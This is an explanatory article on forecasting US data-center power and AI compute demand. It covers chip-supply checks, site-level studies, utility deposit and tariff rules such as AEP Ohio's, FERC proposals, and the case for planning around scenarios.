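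To estimate supply, London Economics International started with the 3.85 million data-center chips that the three main makers shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. Production would reach 7.9 million chips in 2030, and the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW of load worldwide. Meeting the 57 GW of growth forecast for the US would therefore take 90% of those chips, but the country accounted for slightly less than half of demand. With half the chips, the US could support only 31.5 GW of new load, about 45% less than forecast. The consultancy concluded that data-center developers were requesting more power than they planned to use.

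The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the report, but most of the report's assumptions about demand and power per chip worked against its conclusion. Its weak point was its assumption about supply growth. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing equipment rose from $38.9 billion to $102.3 billion between the fiscal years ending in January 2024 and January 2025, and Epoch AI doesn't think the price of Nvidia's main chip rose. Shipments of Nvidia's leading chips must therefore have grown by far more than 19%.

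The figures for 2025 were also too low. London Economics International's assumptions imply that all the chips made that year would need about 7.7 GW. Nvidia alone had shipped 3 million Blackwells by the end of October, most of them in 2025. At about 2.1 kilowatts each, plus 20% for cooling and losses, they need about 7.5 GW. That total leaves out the Blackwells shipped in November and December, the Hoppers that Nvidia was still selling, and every chip from Google, Amazon and AMD.

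Supply has continued to grow quickly since then. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that this had been the pace for the processing power of chips sold each quarter since 2024. Power needs grow more slowly than processing power, but even modest growth changes the result. Suppose new chips needed 8 GW in 2025:

- If that amount grows 10% a year, the chips sold from 2025 to 2030 support 62 GW.
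- If it grows 30% a year, they support 102 GW, and the US forecasts would take 56% of them instead of 90%.

Chip supply is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject forecasts as large as those utilities made in mid-2025. Those forecasts could still be too high because of duplicate requests. Many planners have also raised their forecasts since then, so the check against chip supply would need to be repeated with current figures. The check would be most reliable for the next year or two, when factory space is largely fixed. Chip makers build more factories when they expect more orders, so any estimate of the supply limit in 2030 depends on a forecast of demand.

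### Counting data centers one by one

The Harvard-led study *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated the electricity use of 403 "hyperscale" sites, the very large data centers that serve cloud and AI companies, between May 2024 and April 2025. The researchers began with a list of 675 sites from a private data vendor, which Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* identifies as Baxtel. They used satellite images and building maps to confirm the sites, and kept those whose floor area they could establish.

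The average site could draw up to 39.9 MW, so the calculation is roughly:

- Total capacity: 403 × 39.9 MW = 16.1 GW
- Energy at full power: 16.1 GW × 8,760 hours = 141 TWh
- Energy at 58% of full power: 141 TWh × 0.58 = 82 TWh

The central estimate of 82 TWh was about 1.8% of US electricity consumption. The range runs from 68 TWh, if the sites drew 48% of their capacity on average, to 99 TWh, if they drew 70%. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* gives the same range for the version that Nature Sustainability published on November 16, 2026. The estimate of carbon emissions fell from 45 million metric tons in the June preprint to 25.7 million in the published paper, although the electricity figures hardly changed.

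The range from 68 to 99 TWh covers only uncertainty about how much of their capacity the sites used, not errors in their listed capacity or the 272 sites that the researchers left out. Using International Energy Agency figures, Guidi and colleagues estimate that their sample used between 56% and 82% of the electricity consumed by all US hyperscale sites. Guidi has called the result a "floor estimate" for data centers, but the preprint doesn't present it as a formal lower bound, because the sites might have drawn a smaller share of their capacity than the study assumed.

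The researchers used the images only to confirm that buildings existed and how large they were. Almost all the capacity figures came from the vendor. Floor area is a poor guide to power because newer AI sites fit much more equipment into the same space. The researchers estimated capacity from building size, climate and grid region for only six sites. They also couldn't separate AI from other computing. Can Hankendi, a data-center researcher at Boston University who wasn't involved, found the assumptions reasonable and told reporters that the study gives "ballpark numbers to start from".

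Virginia allows a partial check because Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, has published its own estimate. The study's 142 Virginia sites used about 21.4 TWh, which Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* puts at 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state in 2024. Dominion estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. At first glance, the study appears to have missed almost half of the load.

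However, the study's percentage is a share of all electricity sales in Virginia, while Dominion's is a share of its own sales. Dominion's figure also includes smaller data centers and covers a later year, after more sites had opened. The difference in total sales alone could explain a good part of the gap. If Dominion sold two-thirds of Virginia's electricity and served all 142 sites, the same 21.4 TWh would be about 23% of its sales. The comparison suggests that the study's figure is low for data centers as a whole, as expected from its design, but it can't show by how much.

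A utility's sales leave out power that a data center generates on site. Gas generators with a total capacity of about 2 GW were powering four US data centers in June 2026, according to Grist, and companies have proposed another 143 GW. Forecasters can check these plans from outside because generators need air permits, which are public records. Only about two dozen of the 74 proposed plants had a permit, so a forecaster has good reason not to count the full 143 GW.

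### Training runs are a poor guide to total compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. An outsider who infers compute from a model's capabilities will overestimate it if the developer has found a way to get the same result with fewer operations.

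Kaplan was writing about individual models, so his statement doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Anthropic had. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second at the 8-bit precision Epoch AI uses for comparison. Running at 40% of that speed, 1.19 million H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. Even at half that rate, training would take less than three days.

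Training the released models therefore took only a small part of a year's compute. The rest was available for experiments, unreleased models and serving users. A forecaster who added up the training runs of released models would miss nearly all of Anthropic's demand, however accurate the figure for each run. Estimates based on chips, power and spending avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the chips are used.

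Kaplan's correction does show that outsiders can repeatedly make the same kind of error in the same direction. They had no direct evidence of how many operations each run took, so more analysts using the same assumptions would not have corrected the error. His statement is hard to check for the same reason, and Anthropic has an interest in what its rivals believe about its compute.

### When every chip is sold

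Chip sales, like usage data, leave out demand that suppliers couldn't meet. If customers would buy 30 million H100-equivalents at today's prices but chip makers can deliver only 20 million, an analyst who counts sales will record demand of 20 million. If factories then raise output to 25 million, recorded demand will rise by a quarter, even though customers still want 30 million.

Rental prices suggest that chips really are scarce. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that long-term rents were about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI. Under a deal that began in October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is around $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly three times the 2025 rate. Contract length or included services may explain some of the difference,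 but such a large increase would be surprising if chips were plentiful.

An analyst still can't tell from the price how many more chips customers would have bought at the old rate. That depends on how sharply purchases fall as prices rise, and there is little past data on this for AI compute. The missing figure matters to a chip maker deciding whether to build a factory, because it needs to know about the customers it is turning away. It matters less to a grid planner, who needs to know how many data centers will actually run, after any chip shortage has reduced that number.

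Sales can also overstate the compute in use. Overheating reportedly delayed the use of many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after customers had received them. Buyers may also order chips before they have anywhere to install them, to secure supply. Epoch AI notes that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking.

### How much still comes from the companies

Many of the traces are company disclosures. Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI depends on a capacity figure that OpenAI chose to publish, so if that figure were 20% too high, the estimate would be about 20% too high. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a competitor's memo to investors. Even the count of Nvidia chips relies on Nvidia's comments about its sales mix.

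Some of these disclosures deserve more trust than others. Auditors check a company's annual revenue, and executives can face fraud charges if they falsify it. SpaceX's chip counts appear in a filing that carries similar legal risks. A capacity figure in a blog post or a leaked memo carries much less legal risk. A forecaster could reasonably give more weight to Broadcom's revenue than to OpenAI's view of Anthropic.

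Companies can also stop disclosing. Google explained how it divided its AI compute in 2025 but not in 2024, so Epoch AI had to assume that DeepMind's share in 2024 was between 25% and 75%, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess". The resulting estimate for 2024 ranges from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. The 2025 estimate is considerably narrower because of one sentence from Google's finance chief.

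The further ahead an outside forecast looks, the more it depends on what companies say. Construction is visible before a site opens, and the market tracker Clearview counted 578 US data centers being built, compared with 1,163 in operation the year before, according to Connecticut Public. But an analyst can't tell from a building site which chips will go inside or when they will start running. Epoch AI has no formal forecast of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute for the end of 2026. To show that OpenAI's was still growing fast, it cited testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Most of the chips for 2027 and later don't exist yet, so an outside analyst has to extend past trends or ask the companies what they plan to buy.

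## The case for counting only demand backed by money

A plan is easier to believe if the company will lose money by abandoning it. Applying for grid power costs a data-center developer little, so it can apply even for projects it will probably never build. Suppose it must put down a $10 million deposit, which it forfeits if it doesn't build. A developer that is 90% sure of its project would lose $1 million on average, and one that is only 20% sure would lose $8 million. Doubtful projects are therefore more likely to drop out, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how sure each developer was.

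A forecast can change greatly depending on which projects it counts. The clean-energy research group RMI reports in *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* that large projects in Georgia Power's pipeline could need more than 68 GW by 2032, about four times the utility's historic peak. As of May 2026, over 60 GW of that had no binding contract or financial commitment behind it. A forecaster who counted only committed projects would start with less than 8 GW.

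The money also protects other customers if the forecast is wrong. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports that the Brattle Group, a consultancy, modeled one very large new customer and found that it could cut everyone else's rates by about 6% or raise them by about 9%, depending partly on whether the customer arrived as promised. If the customer doesn't arrive, a forfeited deposit pays for some of the equipment the utility built for it.

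### What a developer can put at risk

A study fee pays engineers to work out which lines and substations a project needs. The developer usually can't get it back, so the fee deters anyone who doesn't think the study is worth the price. A deposit is typically larger, and the utility returns it under certain conditions. Those conditions matter as much as the amount, because a developer that can reclaim its deposit whenever it withdraws gives up only the use of the cash.

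Under a minimum-payment contract, the customer reserves capacity and pays for most of it even if they use none. Such a contract is usually the largest commitment because it lasts for years.

Utilities may also ask a developer to prove that it controls its site, through ownership, a lease or an option to buy. This removes applications from developers that have not secured land. However, options can be cheap, and one developer can hold them in several places.

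An honest developer loses almost nothing by disclosing the requests it has made elsewhere. Disclosure lets utilities recognize the same project in two queues, but only if somebody checks the answers or penalizes false ones.

### One project, five applications

A hypothetical data-center developer needs one 200 MW site, which would earn it a profit of $105 million. It can apply to five utilities, each of which independently has a 50% chance of offering power in time. The developer will accept only one offer.

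If applying is free, a company should apply to all five utilities. One application gives it a 50% chance of an offer, and five give it a 97% chance of at least one. The fifth application adds only 3.1 percentage points, but that is worth $3.3 million, so a $100,000 study fee wouldn't deter the company. Together, the utilities would record 1,000 MW of requests for a single 200 MW project.

Now suppose each utility takes a deposit. It returns the money if it can't offer power in time or if the developer builds there, and keeps it if the developer turns down the offer. The fifth application makes a difference only when the fifth utility makes an offer. In that case, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the other four have all failed, and the developer gains $105 million. There is a 15 in 16 chance that it has another offer already, and it forfeits a deposit. The gain and the loss balance when:

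Deposit × 15/16 = $105 million × 1/16

Deposit = $7 million

The same calculation gives the break-even deposit for each earlier application.

| Applications | Chance of at least one offer | Requests on record | Deposit at which the last application stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 MW | None, since the developer gets it back |
| 2 | 75% | 400 MW | $105 million |
| 3 | 88% | 600 MW | $35 million |
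| 4 | 94% | 800 MW | $15 million |
| 5 | 97% | 1,000 MW | $7 million |

Seven million dollars is $35,000 per megawatt. With a deposit above that, the developer drops the fifth application but still applies in four places. Cutting the number to two takes a deposit of $175,000 per megawatt, and cutting it to one takes a deposit as large as the whole profit.

A deposit that discourages duplicate requests when power is plentiful may do very little in a shortage, because a backup is more valuable when each application is less likely to succeed. If each utility had only a 20% chance of making an offer, the fifth application would be worth making until the deposit reached about $73 million.

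### AEP Ohio

The most complete record of how such rules work comes from the utility AEP Ohio. It had stopped signing up data centers in central Ohio because its lines couldn't bring in more power. Developers were waiting with requests for more than 30 GW, compared with the utility's own peak demand of about 10.5 GW. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a special tariff (a set of prices and terms) for data centers (PUCO, 2025).

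AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 MW or more. A developer must control its land, name the exact location and state how quickly its load will grow. It also pays a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size. After the study, it has 60 days to sign contracts with these main terms:

- The customer pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, or somewhat less if the site is smaller than about 117 MW.
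- The reserved capacity can build up over as long as four years, and the contract then runs for eight more.
- The customer provides collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract. AEP Ohio waives this for companies that have both a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times the collateral.
- A customer that cancels before service begins, or delays by more than 12 months, repays the full cost of building its connection.
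- Five years after the build-up, a customer can leave by paying another three years of minimum charges, so it still pays for about eight years.

If AEP Ohio charged $10 a month for each kilowatt, a 200 MW customer would owe at least $163 million over those eight years. The developer in the five-site example would not sign a spare contract on these terms, because the contract would cost more than the project's profit.

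By the September 2025 deadline, developers had paid for studies of 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 MW, according to AEP Ohio (2025). They later signed contracts for 5,642 MW, including 4,842 MW in central Ohio, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Developers thus paid for studies of about 43% of the capacity they had first proposed and signed contracts for about 43% of the capacity studied, or 19% of the original total.

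The first drop is surprising because the study cost so little. Even if all 36 sites had paid the top fee, the cost would have been less than $280 per megawatt, far too little to deter a developer with a serious project and a few backups. Much of the missing 17 GW probably came from projects with no land or definite location.

The second drop has more than one possible cause. AEP Ohio attributes it to "more speculative or uncertain" projects not signing, as quoted in Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). But the utility had told applicants that it couldn't serve any of them until about the end of 2031, and that some 4.4 GW would wait until around 2033. A developer with a tenant ready to move in by 2028 would have had a good reason to go elsewhere, so some of the 7.4 GW that disappeared from Ohio may still be real demand.

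The Ohio Manufacturers' Association is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court. It argues that the 30 GW figure was speculative and that signing fewer contracts doesn't change what AEP reports to PJM, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. The speculative nature of the 30 GW is a good reason not to treat the fall to 5.6 GW as a forecast correction. In a presentation to PJM, AEP (2025) counted only the new Ohio projects that had paid for a study, which already left out most of the 30 GW. The claim about AEP's reports to PJM seems too strong, because RMI found that AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third after the tariff, to 7.6 GW.

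The new rules also cover only 5.6 GW of the utility's 17.8 GW of commitments due by 2035. Customers signed for the other 12.2 GW, more than two-thirds of the total, before the tariff took effect, and AEP Ohio exempts those customers from it for now.

### Indiana Michigan Power

AEP Ohio's sister company, Indiana Michigan Power, adopted its own terms for large customers in a 2025 settlement. These customers make long-term financial commitments and need the state commission's approval to reduce their contracted capacity, for example from 500 MW to 200 MW. AEP says the new terms across its utilities run up to 12 years or longer, with minimum payments above 80%, depending on the state.

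RMI reports that Indiana Michigan Power's forecast for 2030 fell by about half, to 3.2 GW, which is still 66% of its historic peak. RMI credits the tariff, but it compares the utility's forecasts from before and after the tariff without checking them against a similar utility that kept its old rules. One or two large customers changing their plans could account for much of a drop of this size.

Neither case yet shows whether the remaining forecast is accurate. A good filter keeps projects that are completed at a higher rate than the ones it removes. It is too early to measure this in Ohio, where most of the sites that signed won't have power for years.

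### Texas and the regional grid operators

In 2024, ERCOT told Texas lawmakers that peak demand could nearly double by 2030, and the lawmakers found that regulators had no way to check this. The resulting law requires data-center developers to disclose whether they have requested power elsewhere in Texas, as Levy (2025) reports in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*. It also calls for standards for developers to show a substantial financial commitment to a site.

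If all five applications in the example were in Texas and the developer disclosed them honestly, a planner could count 200 MW instead of 1,000 MW without requiring a deposit. But the law, like a regional registry, doesn't cover requests made elsewhere. A developer with one application in Texas and four in PJM's region would have nothing to report, and PJM has found that developers often keep their other requests secret for competitive reasons.

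In June 2026, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Among other things, it wanted a non-refundable application fee, according to a presentation by ISO New England, one of the six. All six had filed proposals by December 1. The table draws on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

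| Grid operator | Proposed payments and commitments |
|---|---|
| ISO New England | $50,000 non-refundable fee and $150,000 study deposit; later, credit support and an exit fee tied to the cost of grid upgrades |
| PJM | Stricter readiness and financial requirements, earlier in the process |
| MISO (central US) | Standard contracts to recover costs, with security tied to the upgrades a customer needs |
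| SPP (Great Plains) | Customers pay for upgrades above a cap, over as long as 40 years, and provide security |
| NYISO (New York) | Security agreements and rules for allocating upgrade costs |
| CAISO (California) | Local utilities keep the lead role |

New England's two payments total $1,000 per megawatt for a 200 MW site. They would cover the cost of the study but wouldn't deter the developer in the example, for whom a fifth application is worth filing until the deposit reaches $35,000 per megawatt. The later agreements on grid upgrades put far more money at stake. SPP's cap is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, so if a 200 MW project needed $60 million of upgrades, the customer would owe the $35 million above the cap.

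PJM's public summary gives no dollar amounts. For comparison, PJM's fast track for new power plants requires a $500,000 study deposit plus $15,000 per megawatt, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). MISO has been developing a fast track for data centers paired with new power plants. New Project Media's *QUEUE UPDATE: MISO developing expedited queue process for large loads* lists the main payment for that track as $30,000 per megawatt, close to the amount in the example.

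Grid operators have to justify a higher deposit. In another case, PJM wanted electricity suppliers to post $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, and FERC objected that PJM hadn't justified the rate (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026). To justify a deposit large enough to stop duplicate requests, an operator would need evidence about developers' profits and their chances of getting power elsewhere.

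FERC hasn't yet ruled on the November proposals. New England's process would start in June 2027, and PJM expects to open its first application window in November 2027. The data-center industry supports checks on whether projects are commercially ready. But its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warned PJM that studying power plants and data centers together could lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

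### Companies that can't pay, and companies that easily can

Critics can object that deposits remove poor companies as well as insincere ones. AEP Ohio's terms do favor rich companies. In the 200 MW example, a small data-center developer would have to post at least $82 million in collateral, while a company with a high credit rating and enough cash would post none. AEP says in documentation for PJM that most data-center customers with contracts at its Ohio and Indiana utilities are large hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud and AI sites.

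This is less of a problem for a forecaster than for the small developer. A project that can't raise money probably won't open, however sincere its backers are. Igal Feibush, who runs a data-center development company in Pennsylvania, told Levy that the vast majority of projects won't be built because many backers don't know what it takes to build a data center.

The filter causes an error when a small developer could have financed the building but not the collateral as well. The local forecast is correct, since nothing gets built there, but the tenant still wants compute. National demand is unchanged if the tenant rents space in another state, but if it can't find any, a count of signed contracts misses its demand.

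Rich companies present the opposite problem, because they can afford to pay for capacity they may never use. SB Energy, a data-center developer, has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines to a planned 10 GW campus in southern Ohio, according to AEP Ohio (2026). That is $420,000 per megawatt, more than enough to deter most duplicate requests in the example. But filling the campus would take about 4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would cost $130 billion to $170 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The transmission lines would cost about 3% of that. An AI developer with similar resources could reasonably pay this much to secure a site before deciding whether to fill it.

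One AEP Ohio rule makes such an option less attractive. A customer can transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center but can't charge for the transfer, so customers can't reserve power just to resell it at a profit.

Signed contracts across the parent company, American Electric Power, suggest that customers are still reserving more power than they will soon use. Its contracted load doubled from 28 GW to 56 GW between October 2025 and February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*. Chief executive Bill Fehrman said in February that these gigawatts "are not speculative", because customers had signed for them. Contracted load reached 84 GW by October 2026 after a further 22% jump, most of which came from a 10.4 GW SB Energy data center in Ohio, as Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission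 spending*.

However, the earlier calculation from chip supply implies that all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2025 to 2030 would support roughly 62 to 102 GW. One utility group is very unlikely to serve most of them. Some of the 84 GW is for later years or other industries, but a forecaster who expected all of it by 2030 would almost certainly be wrong.

### Beyond the signed contracts

AEP Ohio's contracts last up to 12 years, but a forecaster can use them to predict growth for fewer years than that, because fewer customers sign for a site they would open in 2035 than for one they need in 2029. Suppose customers have signed for a total of 3 GW by 2029 and 5 GW by 2031, with no additional power contracted for later years. A forecast based only on contracts would stay at 5 GW after 2031, even if demand continued to grow.

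PJM requires stronger evidence from projects that are due sooner. According to RMI, a project due within three years must show a firm commitment, such as a service contract or construction work. For later projects, PJM can accept milestones such as control of the land, or count only part of the load.

Forecasters need to adjust even near-term contracted demand downward. ERCOT assumes that contracted projects will start 180 days late and that only half of the requested load will materialize, because earlier projects started late and used less power than requested. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of the US data-center capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time, according to EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026).

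Power contracts, like surveys of electricity use, cover megawatts, not compute. To count only the compute demand that is backed by money, a neutral body would need to see chip orders that buyers can't cancel and cloud contracts with minimum payments. An AI developer that rents its compute makes its largest commitments in those cloud contracts, which a utility has no reason to see.

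## The case for scenarios in place of one forecast

Even a neutral body that could read every cloud contract and chip order would lack information that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what people will pay for AI in 2031, how many operations each task will take, or what state governments will allow. On this view, planners should prepare for several levels of demand instead of building for one.

In a guide for regulators written with the energy group GridLab, Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, points to two unknowns: how much compute people will use, and how much electricity each unit of compute will need. Jonathan Koomey has studied the electricity use of computers for more than two decades. He also gave the argument as an equation in an August talk, Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*:

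Electricity use = computations ÷ computations per kilowatt-hour

Suppose that over five years the number of computations grows between 5-fold and 20-fold, while efficiency improves between 2-fold and 5-fold. Electricity use could stay flat (5 ÷ 5) or rise tenfold (20 ÷ 2). The extremes are less likely than the middle, partly because cheaper compute encourages people to use more of it. But a forecaster who is moderately unsure of both inputs will still be very unsure of the result.

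Compute forecasts have the same difficulty, because compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the operations per task. Better algorithms reduce the operations per task, while AI agents that work through many steps increase them. Demand also depends on price, and Koomey argues that companies have been selling AI services for far less than they cost to deliver. If he is right, today's usage is weak evidence of how much customers would buy at full price.

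Koomey expects strong growth in the near term, but he told the Ohio Manufacturers' Association that "nobody has any idea" what happens after that. The association is fighting AEP Ohio's tariff in court and has its own reasons to doubt high forecasts.

### Earlier forecasts of computing and electricity

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. At that rate, traffic would grow almost 13-fold in a year and about 160-fold in two. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, compared the claim with traffic measurements and found that traffic was doubling roughly once a year, or quadrupling every two years. It had grown at something like the faster rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept quoting the figure after growth slowed.

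A dispute over computers' share of US electricity followed the same pattern. A 1999 Forbes article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", made it widely known. Those who expected a power shortage claimed that the internet used 8% of the country's electricity and that all computers used 13%, a share they said would rise to 50% within 10 to 20 years. Koomey, their opponent in the dispute, put the shares at 1% and 3%. Later figures support him. Even in 2024, all computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity, according to his guide.

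In Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), the economist Severin Borenstein says that internet usage rose twentyfold over the same period while its electricity consumption less than doubled. A forecaster who predicted usage perfectly but assumed that electricity would grow in proportion would have missed the efficiency gains and overestimated consumption more than tenfold.

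The traffic claim and the 13% share don't fully support the case for scenarios, because both were mistakes about the present. Better measurement corrected the first and could have prevented the second, which is an argument for surveys. Power utilities are a harder test of measurement, because they had decades of accurate meter readings and still made large forecasting errors.

Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that this growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants. Energy prices then jumped, demand growth slowed, and only one plant opened. In 1983, the system announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.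 Some customers are still paying for the unfinished plants.

The error has also occurred in calmer times. In 2018, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared the forecasts 12 western US utilities made in the mid-2000s with what happened. Most had overestimated both total consumption and peak demand, largely because they expected the economy to grow faster than it did. Some had also examined higher and lower cases, but the researchers found that this analysis had little connection with what the utilities later did. Publishing a range is therefore not enough if planners still build for the middle of it.

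### Errors in the other direction

A neutral body can't correct forecasts of data-center load by subtracting a fixed percentage, because some recent ones have been too low. US data centers took 25% more power from the grid in 2025 than in 2024, more than some of the most bullish forecasters had expected, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

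Forecasters have responded by raising their figures sharply. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* adds up the five-year forecasts that US utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. The total growth they expected in summer peak demand rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for roughly 90 GW of the latest figure. Inside Climate News reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its estimate of US data-center demand in 2035 by 83% in six months, to 194 GW. Forecasters can have learned little in those six months about what will determine demand in 2035.

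Ranges can fail as well. In 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, expected data centers to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to the World Resources Institute. Less than two years later, in February 2026, EPRI's *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026) gave a range of 9% to 17%, with a low end about equal to the old high end.

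EPRI builds the range from lists of projects. Its low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. For a hypothetical region with 10 GW under construction, 20 GW in advanced planning and 40 GW in early planning, the low case is 14 GW (9 + 5) if "most" means 90%, and the high case is 42 GW (10 + 20 + 12). Neither case allows for unannounced projects, so many new announcements can raise the whole range, as apparently happened between 2024 and 2026.

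### The Texas pause

In July 2026, EIA expected electricity load in Texas to grow 14% in 2027. Governor Abbott paused new data-center projects on August 3, and EIA cut its 2027 growth forecast to 6% that month, DiSavino reported for Reuters in *La consommation d'électricité aux États-Unis devrait atteindre des niveaux records* (2026). A month later, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) lowered expected 2027 electricity sales in Texas and three neighboring states from 829 to 790 TWh, a difference of about 4.5 GW in average load.

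Demand in Texas wasn't weakening at the time. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's weekly average peaks stayed above a record from 2023 for six weeks from late July. Honest reports from every data-center developer wouldn't have helped much in July either, because the companies didn't control the governor's decision.

A forecaster could have allowed for a pause in advance. If EIA had thought a pause 20% likely, its average forecast would have been 12.4% growth (0.8 × 14% without a pause + 0.2 × 6% with one), a rate it expected in neither case. A utility would have done better to know both the 14% and the 6%.

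The national forecast changed much less. In January, EIA expected US electricity use to grow 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA forecasts strongest four-year growth in U.S. electricity demand since 2000* (2026). The November totals in Infobae (2026) imply about 2.1% and 1.5%. The yearly rates changed a lot, partly because of a hot summer, but two-year growth fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. This suggests that a governor's decision can make a state forecast badly wrong while barely affecting the national one, particularly if the projects move to other states. It doesn't prove that national data-center load is predictable, because most US electricity goes to other uses.

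Project size also makes local forecasts harder. London Economics International points out that a forecasting error does more damage when the customer is very large. If ten proposed 500 MW campuses each have an independent 50% chance of opening, on average five will open and use 2.5 GW, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the total will be at least 1 GW higher or lower. If the same 5 GW came from 1,000 factories of 5 MW each, with the same odds, the total would almost certainly be within 0.3 GW of the average. A fall in AI investment would affect every campus at once, though, so forecasting for a whole country doesn't reduce that risk.

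### A scenario that people took for a forecast

In online discussions in the fall of 2026, people claimed that building data centers would take more than 3% of US economic output. The figure comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study of how companies could pay for a very large expansion. In the September draft, companies complete 183 GW of US data centers by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt, or $7.5 trillion. Spending on projects that open later brings the total to $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of output a year from 2025 to 2032.

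In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, the economist Greenstein (2026) objects to how people used the number. A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions. A forecast, as he defines it, has to allow for prices, bottlenecks, politics and how companies respond to one another, and it assigns probabilities to several outcomes. He notes that a later version of the paper gave a capacity of 188 GW, a cost of nearly $9 trillion and a figure of 3.2% of output. Capacity had risen slightly from the earlier version, while the cost had fallen by more than $1 trillion.

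Social media users were only partly to blame for the confusion, because the September draft's introduction says "we estimate that 183 GW is completed by 2032", which most readers would take as a prediction. Greenstein found, deep in an appendix, that the draft describes this figure as a scenario. A neutral body that publishes scenarios should expect newspapers to quote the highest one without its assumptions.

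Greenstein only partly agrees with those who want scenarios in place of forecasts. He thinks officials need forecasts to decide on power lines, tax breaks and permits. He also offers a rough forecast of his own, as he considers it plausible that companies will build half of the 3.2%.

### From a range to a decision

Even when the forecast is a range, a planner has to choose how much capacity to build, but can often build some now and wait to decide on the rest. Suppose a utility's data-center customers will need either 1 GW or 3 GW of new power plants. Plants cost $2 billion per gigawatt if ordered now and $2.5 billion if ordered later in a hurry.

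| Plan | Cost if customers need 1 GW | Cost if customers need 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Build 3 GW now | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Build 2 GW now and 1 GW later if necessary | $4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Build 1 GW now and 2 GW later if necessary | $2 billion | $7 billion |

Building everything now wastes $4 billion if demand is low. Building for the midpoint of 2 GW wastes $2 billion if demand is low and $0.5 billion if it is high. Starting with 1 GW wastes nothing if demand is low and $1 billion if it is high. A planner who wants to limit the worst-case waste would therefore build in stages, and can decide this without estimating which outcome is more likely.

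The utility also needs to decide in advance what will trigger the next stage. RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* suggests that regulators approve a first group of plants and make later ones depend on evidence such as signed contracts, deposits and construction progress. The utility can then use the counts of committed demand from the previous section to judge when to build more, and doesn't have to treat them as a forecast for 2035.

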